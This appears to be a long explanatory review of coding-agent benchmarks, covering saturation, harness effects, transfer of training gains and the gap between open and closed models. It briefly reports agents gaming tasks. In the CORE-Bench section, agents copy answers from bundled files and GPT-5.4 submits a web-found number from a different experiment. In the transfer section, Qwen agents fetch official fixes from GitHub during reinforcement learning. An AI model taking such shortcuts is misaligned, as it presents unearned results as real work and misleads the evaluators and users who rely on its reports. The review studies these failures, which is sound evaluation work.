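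Removing tasks can't explain Fable 5's gain, because it solved more tasks from a smaller set: about 29 of 66 on version 4.0, compared with about 25 of 74 on version 3.0. The repairs and the longer time limit probably explain the gain, but they didn't help every model equally. GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly ahead of Fable 5 on version 3.0 and 7 points behind on version 4.0.

The change of version affected an open model even more. In Moonshot's July figures, GLM-5.2 scored 82.7 per cent on version 2.1, 2 points behind Opus 4.8. On version 3.0, in the same harness as Opus, it scored 5.1 per cent, about a quarter of Opus's 21.1. Time limits may partly explain the low score, since open models often run on slower servers and the team later extended the limits. But the older score still makes the two models look closer than the newer test suggests.

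Old scores stay in circulation because companies rarely rewrite launch announcements and model cards, and keep quoting retired tests. Ganhotra notes that Anthropic reported Verified and Pro scores for Claude Opus 4.7 and added in a footnote that its checks for memorisation had flagged some of the problems. Companies also use their own tests. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1 per cent on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5 for GPT-5.4, but gave no results for other companies' models and no details of how it had built or checked the test.

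Rerunning old models on the new version would solve the problem, but it would be expensive. The Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard lists costs for 22 of its 23 entries, totaling about $80,000. Version 4.1 was cheaper to adopt because only the graders changed, which let Artificial Analysis apply the new graders to the saved output of earlier runs.

### What a saturated benchmark can still measure

Nadgir and colleagues kept using CORE-Bench after its scores had reached the top. In the benchmark's hardest form, an agent has to reproduce a paper's results using its code, data and README file. The agent must install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the output. The study tested only closed models, from OpenAI and Anthropic.

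The researchers first read the agents' records, using a language model to help flag suspicious runs. They found 15 errors in the benchmark's 45 tasks, including wrong reference answers and tasks that nobody could solve. They also found 20 tasks in which an agent could copy the answer from a file that came with the paper instead of running the code. Nadgir and colleagues argue that weaker agents would not have revealed most of these problems, because they failed before reaching them.

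The team corrected or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones to make a 39-task version, CORE-Bench v1.1. The benchmark was still saturated. The best of 20 combinations of model and harness solved all 39 tasks, and several others missed only one, scoring 97.4 per cent. The interval for the perfect score extends down to 91 per cent. By the six-task rule, a single run can't distinguish a perfect agent from one that scores 87 per cent.

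The team tested 12 setups of OpenAI's Codex on 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, to see whether the high scores were limited to familiar fields. The setups scored between 84 and 100 per cent. This is good evidence that the agents had not merely adapted to the original disciplines, but the scores may be slightly too high because, in the last round of checks, the researchers looked for errors only in tasks that agents had failed. They removed five of those tasks, but any task that agents had passed by mistake would have stayed in.

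The harness also had a strong effect that scores near the top did not show. This table gives pass rates in per cent, with some variation in the reasoning effort settings.

| Model | Maker's own harness | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3 | 82.1 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9 | 84.6 | 51.3 |

The best and worst results in the study both came from CORE-Agent, where GPT-5.4 scored 44 points lower than in Codex at the same reasoning setting. One task shows how this could happen. In CORE-Agent, the links to the paper's data pointed to the wrong folder, so the agent found no data. Opus 4.6 repaired the links and passed, but GPT-5.4 searched the web for the published result and submitted a number from a different experiment.

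Opus 4.5 scored the same in OpenCode and CORE-Agent, but its outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. The researchers calculate that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 would each have solved every task if run in the best harness for that task. Part of this gain comes from having several attempts, since the best of three runs in one harness would also beat a single run.

The team then ran five OpenAI models five more times and asked each for its confidence after every run. The models passed 93 per cent of the time, but their average confidence was only 32 per cent. Confidence fell when commands had produced error messages, although these errors were unrelated to the final result. None of the models was better than random guessing at telling its successes from its failures. There were too few failures to measure this ability precisely, but Rabanser and colleagues found a similar weakness on GAIA.

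Cost separated the leaders better than accuracy did. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at high effort both scored 97.4 per cent, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60 per cent less.

### A small trial with people

Finally, the researchers tested whether such an agent saves people time. Five of the paper's authors, all with data science degrees, tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 machine-learning and social-science papers. Two or three people attempted each paper, for a total of 50 sessions of up to three hours each. Participants were randomly assigned to work with GPT-5.4 in Codex or without AI.

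Sessions without the agent took 2.11 times as long (p = 0.002). The real difference may be larger, because 5 of the 25 sessions without AI hit the time limit and none of the others did. The agent did all the work after a person had started it in 19 of its 25 sessions. In one of the remaining six, it made major errors and needed redirection.

Five people are too few to represent researchers in general, and these five knew which sessions used the agent and had a stake in the study. The trial also measured time, not accuracy, and the team had no verified answers for the papers. Still, the trial gives a rough estimate of how much time the agent saved, which a score of 97 per cent can't provide.

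### Harder tests or more measurements?

A laboratory that wants to know whether its new model is the best needs a harder test, because repeating the same one can't rank models by ability when they tie at 97 per cent. A company choosing an open model for routine work may have little use for that ranking. If every candidate can do the work, price and consistency matter more than which one solves the hardest tasks.

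Hard tests can report costs too. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 58.2 per cent, but the full set of runs cost $3,300 for Astra and $600 for Sol. Costs are easier to interpret on a saturated test, where nearly every run succeeds, than on a hard one, where an agent may cost less because it gives up early.

Measuring consistency takes more runs. An agent that fails once in 100 runs is much more reliable than one that fails three times, but their scores differ by only 2 points. Showing that the difference is real would take about 375 runs of each agent if the runs were independent, or nearly ten passes through CORE-Bench's 39 tasks. The actual number is higher because repeated runs of the same task tend to have the same result.

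## Does training that raises one benchmark score raise the others?

A company can raise a model's score on a benchmark by training it on thousands of similar tasks, without using any from the benchmark itself. The higher score may mean that the model has become better at programming, or only at this kind of test. To find out which, researchers look for transfer, which is improvement on tests that the training did not target.

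### How an open coding model is trained

Most model makers publish little about their training data. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues point out in *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) that DeepSeek's V4 paper is more than 50 pages long but covers the data in two paragraphs. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* gives more detail. Its team started with a model already trained on ordinary text and code, then trained it further in five steps.

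1. They made practice tasks. Besides collecting real fixes from GitHub, they planted bugs in projects that already had a working environment. They kept a bug only if the project's tests failed with it and passed again without it, and added a bug report in plain language. This gave about 800,000 tasks.
2. They continued the original training on trillions of tokens of mostly programming material. Some of it was records of an older Qwen model working on the practice tasks. The team kept the share of such synthetic data small, because too much of it can make a model over-specialised.
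3. They trained the model to imitate good answers and successful agent runs, which they had checked by running the code.
4. They trained four copies as specialists. The software engineering copy learned by reinforcement learning: it attempted a task, a script ran the tests, and the training made the behaviour in successful attempts more likely. Its average run grew from 50 turns to 130.
5. They trained a single model to reproduce what the four specialists had learned.

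These practice tasks have the same form as SWE-bench tasks. The team removed tasks that overlapped with the benchmarks, but a model can still learn what a solution to this kind of task usually looks like.

Qwen3-Coder-Next's other scores are mixed compared with those of Qwen3-Next, a general model built on the same base. It did much better on Aider's code editing test (66.2 against 52.9) and on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest (83.1 against 69.6), slightly worse on full-stack web development, and about the same on general knowledge. It did slightly better on one test of writing database queries and worse on another. The two models differ in all their later training, so the comparison can't show which step caused the differences in scores.

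### 1,700 tasks and six benchmarks

The best evidence for broad transfer comes from Surge AI, which sells training data and therefore has an interest in the result. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, October 2026) describes training Moonshot's open Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks written by Surge's experts, of which 1,000 were changes to real repositories and 700 were command-line jobs. The researchers used only reinforcement learning and went through the tasks about once.

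The reward for an attempt was

*R* = *G* × (requested checks passed / requested checks in total)

where *G* is 1 if everything that worked before still works, and 0 otherwise. An attempt that passes 3 of 12 checks earns 0.25. One that passes all 12 but breaks an old feature earns nothing.

Partial credit matters because the training method compares eight attempts at the same task, and the model learns nothing if all eight get the same reward. Suppose a task is so hard that each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success. With pass-or-fail rewards, all eight attempts would fail about 66 per cent of the time. Partial credit gives higher rewards to the failed attempts that came closer, so the model can still learn from them.

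The model's pass rate rose on all six benchmarks that the researchers tried.

| Benchmark | Harness | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, public set | mini-SWE-agent | 60.1 | 64.8 |
| DeepSWE | mini-SWE-agent | 31.0 | 43.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminus 2 | 67.4 | 82.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | mini-SWE-agent | 1.4 | 12.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | mini-SWE-agent | 0.0 | 7.6 |
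| SWE-Marathon | Claude Code | 5.0 | 25.0 |

Taken together, the gains are too large to be chance (p < 0.001). The gains on the benchmarks that came out after Surge had collected its training tasks are also too large to be chance (p = 0.004), and the tasks can't have been modelled on those benchmarks.

The evidence for transfer to new harnesses is weaker. The training used a simple loop much like mini-SWE-agent, so only two rows show results on an unfamiliar harness. The 20-point gain on SWE-Marathon is a difference of four tasks. Artificial Analysis measured the "before" score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with its own setup, so part of that gain could come from the difference in setup.

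Judging from the trajectories, one round of training may have helped so widely because most of the original model's failures on DeepSWE were near-misses. The median failed run passed 86 per cent of the tests for the new feature. One task listed 20 requirements for an addition to FastAPI, a web framework. The original model built nearly all of it but defined two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model put them in the place specified in the description and passed.

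All six benchmarks give full credit or none, so a little more thoroughness can raise every score a lot, just as a small gain in accuracy per step can on long tasks. The study doesn't compare the expert-written tasks with ordinary GitHub tasks, so it doesn't show that the expert-written ones were worth their price.

### From office work to bug fixes

In a second Surge AI study, *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 office tasks unrelated to software, such as reconciling spreadsheets and planning schedules. This raised its score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, which were used only for testing, from 20.5 to 26.3 per cent. The model solved 77 tasks it had failed before and failed about 35 it had solved. The net gain of 42 tasks has a margin of error of about 20, so it is probably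 not luck.

The researchers found that the original model made similar mistakes in planning and coding tasks. When asked to plan a student's schedule using only second-year courses, it noted that STAT1010 broke the rule, but later chose it anyway while fixing an overloaded semester. In a SWE-bench Pro task, it wrote a parser that correctly preserved line endings, then changed the parser to satisfy an outdated test. Both times, it gave up a requirement it had already understood to fix a local problem. The trained model kept to the requirement in both tasks.

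Practice at office work may be only part of the explanation. The original model completed too few tasks to learn from its own attempts, so the team first trained it to imitate 3,000 successful runs by Kimi K2.6, a larger open model. The model may have picked up Kimi's working habits from these runs, and runs on other kinds of task might have taught it the same habits. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their training with an equal amount of software training.

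### Seven models trained for SWE-bench

In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the research arm of the programming-tools company JetBrains, found almost no transfer. They tested seven open models that other groups had trained on agent runs to do well on SWE-bench. If that training had made the models better at programming in general, they should also do better at other work on Django, the project that supplies 46 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

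The team wrote three kinds of Django exercise: writing a function from its description (generation), finishing a half-written one (completion), and finding and fixing a broken one with the help of an error message (repair). LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, was a less closely related test. The table shows each model's change in score, in percentage points, from the model it was built on.

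| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
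| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |

Outside SWE-bench, 18 of the 28 scores fell and 10 rose. Many of the changes are small enough that they could be due to chance, since each model made one attempt at 359 exercises of each kind. Shibaev and colleagues conclude that the models' other coding abilities mostly stayed the same and occasionally got worse. In the worst cases, the model sometimes stopped following the exercise's instructions.

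The models had been trained to search a project, run code and try again, but in these exercises they had no tools and gave a single answer, so they could use little of what they had learned. The models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026.

That objection doesn't apply to the team's own training experiments, in which practice and test exercises both required a single answer. Training Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on completion raised its completion score from 60.2 to 74.7 per cent but lowered its repair score from 47.4 to 24.5. Across all six experiments, 13 of the 18 scores on other exercises fell. The team used one simple training method based on imitation, and a better method might lower the other scores less. DeepSWE-Preview, which has no connection with the DeepSWE benchmark, is the only one of the seven public models that improved on most of the tests. Mehta and colleagues say it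 was trained by reinforcement learning alone, and they cite earlier experiments in which this generalised better than imitation.

### Ninety-five sources of training tasks

The OpenThoughts-Agent project, led mainly from Stanford and Berkeley, tested training data more systematically and published all the data. Raoof and colleagues took 95 sources of tasks, recorded 10,000 agent runs on each, and trained a separate copy of the small open model Qwen3-8B on each set of runs.

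The best source of training data for one benchmark was often not the best for another. A model trained on planted bugs from a collection called SWE-Smith scored 32.3 per cent on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0. One trained on questions from Super User, a help forum for computer users, scored 13.3 and 10.9 per cent. Training on a mix of the four best sources gave 29.3 and 8.2 per cent, which is 3 points lower than SWE-Smith alone on Verified and 1.8 points higher on Terminal-Bench.

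The team then trained the larger Qwen3-32B on 100,000 runs to produce OpenThinkerAgent-32B. They tested it on seven benchmarks, five of which they had not looked at while developing the recipe. The table compares its pass rates, in per cent, with those of the original Qwen3-32B and two models that other groups built on it: DeepSWE-Preview, trained to fix bugs, and Nemotron-Terminal, trained for command-line work.

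| Benchmark | Original Qwen3-32B | DeepSWE-Preview | Nemotron-Terminal-32B | OpenThinkerAgent-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 29.1 | 42.2 | 41.9 | 54.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.5 | 4.9 | 25.1 | 26.2 |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 28.9 | 27.3 | 24.9 | 32.4 |
| BFCL-Parity (calling functions) | 68.3 | 77.2 | 69.1 | 85.9 |
| MedAgentBench (medical) | 6.8 | 8.7 | 62.6 | 47.8 |
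| GAIA, 127 tasks (general assistant) | 9.7 | 16.5 | 22.3 | 23.6 |
| FinanceAgent-Terminal | 9.3 | 10.0 | 40.7 | 44.0 |

Training on bug fixing raised DeepSWE-Preview's score on SWE-bench Verified by 13 points, but it did not raise the Terminal-Bench score and barely raised the scores on the medical and financial tests. Training on command-line tasks improved Nemotron-Terminal's scores on nearly everything except code editing. OpenThinkerAgent, which had the most varied training, improved on all seven benchmarks.

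Some of the largest gains may come mostly from learning to use the test harness rather than from learning about medicine or finance. The team recorded its training runs in the Terminus 2 harness, then tested in both that harness and each model's original one. A model that can hardly operate a command line will fail a financial task however much it knows about finance, so learning to use the harness could raise many scores at once.

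### Benchmarks that share a name for their tasks

Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, cite the JetBrains result and ask how alike the benchmarks are to begin with. They work at Queen's University in Canada and at Huawei Canada. They measured the gold patches of 2,487 Python tasks from five benchmarks in three ways:

- Spread is how much of the project the change reaches, measured as a share of its folders.
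- Novelty is the number of added lines divided by the number of added and deleted lines.
- Centrality combines the affected code's links to other modules, its complexity and how often developers have recently changed it.

Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of the three. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym differed on all three, although developers use SWE-Gym to train models for tests like Verified and both consist of GitHub issues. Benchmarks for new features also differ from each other. FeatBench includes only changes to existing functions. FeatureBench deletes working code and has the agent restore it, so its gold patches are almost entirely additions.

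Some of these differences may be small, because the researchers counted any difference above a fifth of a standard deviation. They also stress that their measurements don't explain why transfer fails. But when they ran six Claude and Qwen agents on all the tasks, the tasks each agent solved tended to have lower spread and centrality than the ones it failed. A model could therefore improve on a benchmark full of small, isolated fixes and still struggle with changes that affect a whole project.

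### Harnesses tuned on one benchmark

Developers can also tune the harness to a benchmark without changing the model. In several recent systems, an agent does this automatically by reading the records of earlier runs, editing the harness and keeping the edits that help.

In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), Lin, Liu and colleagues compared three such methods, all with GPT-5.4 and the same starting harness. They tuned each harness on Terminal-Bench 2, then ran it unchanged on SWE-bench Verified.

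| Harness | What the tuning changes | Terminal-Bench 2 (%) | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | | 69.7 | 75.2 |
| ACE | Written advice for the model | 68.9 | 74.6 |
| Training-Free GRPO | Written lessons from earlier runs | 72.3 | 74.2 |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | Tools, memory and control code as well as instructions | 77.0 | 75.6 |

Training-Free GRPO gained 2.6 points on the benchmark it was tuned on and fell below its starting score on the other. The researchers' own method gained 7.3 points on Terminal-Bench but only 0.4 on Verified, or two tasks out of 500. The differences on Verified are too small to rank the methods. The tuned harness saved money on Verified by using 12 per cent fewer tokens than the starting one, while the two methods that only add text used more.

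The same harness also improved other models' scores on Terminal-Bench, including that of the open DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which rose from 51.7 to 61.8 per cent. But Lin and colleagues had tuned the harness on the same 89 tasks, so some of the gain may come from lessons specific to those tasks. The tuned harness has a memory containing 12 lessons from earlier runs, and adding only this memory to the starting harness raised GPT-5.4's score to 75.3 per cent.

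*DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports better transfer. The Salesforce team tuned the company's own harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and then solved 84.2 per cent of SWE-bench Verified with Claude Opus 4.8. But they compare this with 80.8 per cent for a different harness and give no score for their own harness before tuning. Their results on another benchmark, TerminalWorld, show how much tuning can overfit. On a subset of the tasks used for tuning, the score rose from 50.5 to 100 per cent. On 41 other tasks from the same benchmark, it rose from 61.0 to 68.3 per cent, a gain of three tasks.

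*Beneath the Surface* (2026) found that tuning on one set of tasks can improve results on one new benchmark and worsen them on another. It tested eight harnesses that had been tuned on command-line tasks, running each one eight times on DeepSWE. Seven could solve a wider range of DeepSWE tasks than before tuning, but seven covered a narrower range on a set of general tasks. The four harnesses whose source code the tuning could edit also became slightly less consistent on DeepSWE and more consistent on the general tasks.

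### A model trained only on agent records

Chai (2026), in *SWE-PreTrain*, took specialisation to an extreme by training small models from scratch on 1.76 million records of agents at work, mostly on code, with no general training on books or web pages. The largest has 905 million parameters, not counting the tables that encode its vocabulary, and solved 34 of 91 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A model with 23 million solved three.

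The 91 tasks are unusually easy, because at least three earlier small models had solved each of them. The 34 solved tasks would be 7 per cent of the 484 that Chai could grade. The nanoswe models, which also learned only from agent records, solved 2.2 per cent of the whole benchmark at 0.9 billion parameters and 11.0 per cent at 5.7 billion. In Chai's worked example, the bug report suggests the fix, which is to return a copy of a dictionary instead of the original. The test also used the same four tools as training.

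Chai found none of the benchmark's task descriptions or official fixes in the training data, so the model was probably not just reproducing memorized solutions. Despite very little general training, it had evidently learned enough about searching, editing and testing to fix some real bugs. The score alone doesn't justify assuming that a model knows much else about computers, though a human programmer who could fix the same bugs almost certainly would.

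### What makes a gain carry over

*Hybrid-Gym* (2026) is one of the few experiments that changed one property of the training at a time. It used 50 easy SWE-bench tasks as the test. Practice at locating functions in a repository helped much less when the researchers removed the file-editing commands from the training runs. Practice at writing documentation for a repository helped more than practice at self-contained programming puzzles. Longer runs and more complex tasks also helped. The training and the test mainly had in common the routine of finding a place in a large project and editing it, and skill at writing short programs was a poor substitute for practice at that routine.

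Skills can also carry over to a different form of task if the model gets some practice with that form. In *Kimi-Dev* (2025), Moonshot first trained a model on the separate steps of a bug fix, without an agent loop, and then on up to 5,016 agent runs. On two other SWE-bench variants, this model did better than one trained only on the agent runs, especially when there were few runs. The models in the JetBrains study had no such practice with the new exercises.

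Training gains may not carry over to a different harness, even when the task stays the same. The Qwen Team found that training on runs from one harness helped only a little in others. A model trained on OpenHands runs did poorly in SWE-agent, while training on SWE-agent runs carried over moderately well to OpenHands. Training on more tool-call formats, with the same amount of data, raised the score on SWE-bench Verified. The team also tested whether models could follow the formats of five coding products. Zhipu's GLM-4.7 got every call right in one format and none in another, while Qwen3-Coder-Next scored between 83 and 98 per cent across the five.

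A gain can also carry over because two benchmarks have the same weakness. During reinforcement learning, the Qwen Team's agents learned to fetch the official fix from GitHub, even after the team had removed the project's later history and its link to the site. The team then blocked any command that combined a repository's address with a download tool, and found no more cheating when it read the trajectories. Without the block, the agents' scores could have risen on every benchmark whose fixes are online, even though fetching fixes would not help with a bug that nobody had fixed yet.

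## Do open models keep their standing on tests their makers did not choose?

A company can train its open model for well-known public benchmarks and choose which scores to announce, but it has much less control over a test that someone else builds and keeps private. CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, has run such tests on several leading open models. Two companies have also tested open models on private business code.

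### CAISI's evaluations

In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose the benchmarks before seeing the results. Two are not public. One is a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which a few other organisations may have seen, and the other is PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built.

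DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out two months earlier. CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

Zhipu (Z.ai) released GLM-5.2 in June and ranked it roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, but its overall ability was similar to GPT-5.2's, a model released six months earlier.

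Bad hosting can make an open model look weak, so CAISI ran both open models on its own cloud servers with their makers' recommended settings. It checked each setup by reproducing at least one of the maker's published scores. During the ability tests, it switched off the closed models' outer layer of safeguards because refusals would have lowered their scores.

In most of the agent tests, including both programming ones, every model worked in the same simple harness. Each run had a budget in weighted tokens:

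output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 500,000 different ones, and the harness resends so much history that the total input reaches 20 million. The run uses 200,000 + 115,000 + 400,000 = 715,000 weighted tokens, which is within the PortBench budget of 1 million but over the SWE-bench Verified budget of 500,000.

### SWE-bench Verified and PortBench

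In PortBench, the agent gets a working command-line program and has to rewrite it in another programming language. Hidden tests then check the new version. CAISI hasn't released the tasks, but *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), a similar public benchmark, shows how such grading can work. Its tests run the whole program on set inputs and check the outputs, so the same tests work in any language and however the agent organises the code. The tests have to stay hidden because an agent that can read them can write code that passes them without reproducing the rest of the program.

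This design avoids the most common fault of SWE-bench tasks, which is tests that require something the description leaves out. In a port, the original program shows the correct behaviour, but the agent never has to work out what a user wants.

The table shows CAISI's percentage scores on its two programming tests. The GPT-5.4 mini scores come from the DeepSeek evaluation, and the rest come from the GLM-5.2 evaluation.

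| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6 | 80.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 75.3 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 73.6 | 43.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73 | 41 |

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 36 on PortBench. Based on CAISI's standard errors, the margin of error is about 5 points for the first gap and about 10 for the second, so chance can't explain the 30-point difference between the two gaps.

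Closed models also rank differently on the two benchmarks. Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by 6 points on Verified and trails it by 17 on PortBench, and both gaps are larger than their margins of error. GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model, scores almost the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro on both benchmarks. For all of these models, open or closed, a high Verified score is a poor predictor of performance on PortBench.

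The two columns use different scales, so 36 points on one aren't six times as much as 6 points on the other. PortBench gives partial credit, because its score is the highest share of hidden tests that the ported program passed. A model can score 80 per cent by finishing eight ports out of ten perfectly and getting nowhere with the other two, or by passing 80 per cent of the tests on each of the ten, in which case it may not have produced a single usable program. CAISI's two reports describe the Verified scale differently, one as tasks solved and the other as test cases passed, but the standard errors for most models match pass-or-fail grading of its 489 tasks.

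Top scores on Verified are also close to the maximum, which narrows the gaps between the leading models. This could make GLM-5.2 look closer to GPT-5.5 than it is, but it couldn't reverse the order of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

### Turning the results into one number

CAISI combines its benchmarks with item response theory, a method from school testing. When students sit different exams, nobody can compare their percentages directly. The method uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. CAISI treats the models as students and the tasks as questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

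*p* = σ(θ − δ) = 1/(1 + *e*^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability, θ, equals a task's difficulty, δ, succeeds half the time. A model's odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), are *e*^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities.

CAISI reports ability in points, like a chess rating, and every 200 points multiply the odds by about three. GPT-5.5 got 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800. The gap of 460 points therefore multiplies the odds by 3^(460/200), or about 12. (The GLM-5.2 assessment states the rule as tenfold odds per 400 points, which gives 14. The difference is only rounding.)

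The formula gives GPT-5.5 about a 93 per cent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50 per cent chance of solving. If DeepSeek's chance is 90 per cent, GPT-5.5's is 99 per cent, and if DeepSeek's is 10 per cent, GPT-5.5's is 58 per cent. The same gap in ability can therefore produce almost no difference in scores on an easy benchmark and a very large difference on a harder one.

Despite the odds of 12 to 1, GPT-5.5 solved at most just over twice as many tasks as DeepSeek on any of the nine benchmarks (71 against 32 per cent). The totals are closer than the odds suggest because benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. For example, if DeepSeek had a 95 per cent chance on half the tasks and a 5 per cent chance on the rest, it would score 50 per cent and GPT-5.5 would score about 70.

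The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability on every kind of task, but Opus 4.8 is clearly better than GPT-5.5 at fixing Python bugs and clearly worse at porting programs. The combined score is an average over the tests CAISI chose, and another reasonable choice could give a different gap.

### Objections to CAISI's gap

Brand and Lambert published the best-known criticism in May. Brand, who wrote most of it, attributes the large gap to three of the nine benchmarks: PortBench, the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of security challenges. The scores support this. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 on four of the other six tests and was one point behind on a fifth, yet Opus finished 199 points ahead overall.

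The weighting adds to the effect. CAISI gives each field equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its field. If only these nine tests counted, the puzzles and the security challenges would each make up a fifth of the total and PortBench a tenth, so the three disputed tests would make up half. The full calculation also includes benchmarks from CAISI's earlier evaluations.

But the disputed tests drive the gap partly because they are hard enough to reveal a difference between the models. Four of the other six benchmarks are science and mathematics tests on which both models scored at least 90 per cent, which leaves little room to show that one is better.

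Brand also objects to how CAISI got two of the three scores. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the security challenges and used item response theory to estimate the full score of 32 per cent. The method is reasonable if it predicts the missing results well, but it relies on the same single-ability assumption as the overall score. On ARC-AGI-2, CAISI averaged the results differently from the official leaderboard, so its scores are hard to compare with published ones, but it used the same averaging for every model in its own table.

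PortBench is harder to check, because nobody outside CAISI can inspect its tasks. Reviewers who could inspect the tasks in public benchmarks have often found that a quarter or more were broken. Still, Mythos Preview passed 80 per cent of PortBench's tests, so at most about a fifth of them can be impossible. Broken tests alone therefore can't explain GLM-5.2's score of 42 per cent.

Keeping PortBench private is also a weaker safeguard against training on its tasks for closed models than for open ones. CAISI runs open models on its own servers but sends the tasks to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. There is no evidence that either company has trained on PortBench, but outsiders can't rule it out from the scores.

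CAISI also has a stake in the subject. It belongs to the Department of Commerce, and NIST published CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek with a statement from the Commerce Secretary that "American AI dominates". This is a reason to have someone else check the tasks, but it isn't evidence that the scores are wrong. Choosing the benchmarks in advance also removed one easy way to bias the result.

Brand's last objection is that a simple harness with a fixed token budget may underrate models trained to work in products such as Claude Code or OpenCode. He points out that someone has ported Bun, a JavaScript toolkit, from Zig to Rust, with about a million lines of changes, while tests with simple setups suggest that such work is beyond current models. The example shows that a better setup can achieve more, but this would narrow the gap between open and closed models only if it helped open models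 more, and Brand gives no measurement of that.

### How many months behind?

Epoch AI has tried to express the gap as a delay, using an index that combines many benchmarks and, like CAISI's, relies on item response theory. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and counted back to the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The average delay was four months, up from three in its previous study.

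Epoch AI uses a lenient rule to decide when an open model has caught up. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the scores, and the open model only has to come out ahead in 5 per cent of them. If the open model needed the higher score outright, the delay would be six months. Epoch AI also thinks its estimate of the delay may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and laboratories don't always release their best closed models.

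How far behind a model appears also depends on which release the lag is counted from. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Kimi was eight months behind if the lag is counted from GPT-5's release, but five if it is counted from Gemini 3 Pro's. CAISI counts from GPT-5's release when it compares DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5, so part of its disagreement with Epoch AI may be only a matter of definition.

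*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months old, on Artificial Analysis's general index. The post also notes that the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was well ahead of both, with 60 points to GLM-5.2's 51. An open model can therefore be only a few months behind and still be much less capable than the best closed model, if closed models have just improved quickly.

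In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis divides the history of language models into three eras and argues that the time open models take to catch up halves with each one. It uses different benchmarks for each era, scales the era's best result to 100 and averages the tests. An open model took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview in the reasoning era, and Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5 in the agent era.

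The trend covers only three eras, and its size depends on which closed model the delay is measured from. GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which had scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests. Measured from GPT-5.2, the delay fell by less than a third. Brand, who criticized CAISI's evaluation, also helped SemiAnalysis choose its models and benchmarks, so that critique and SemiAnalysis's analysis aren't fully independent.

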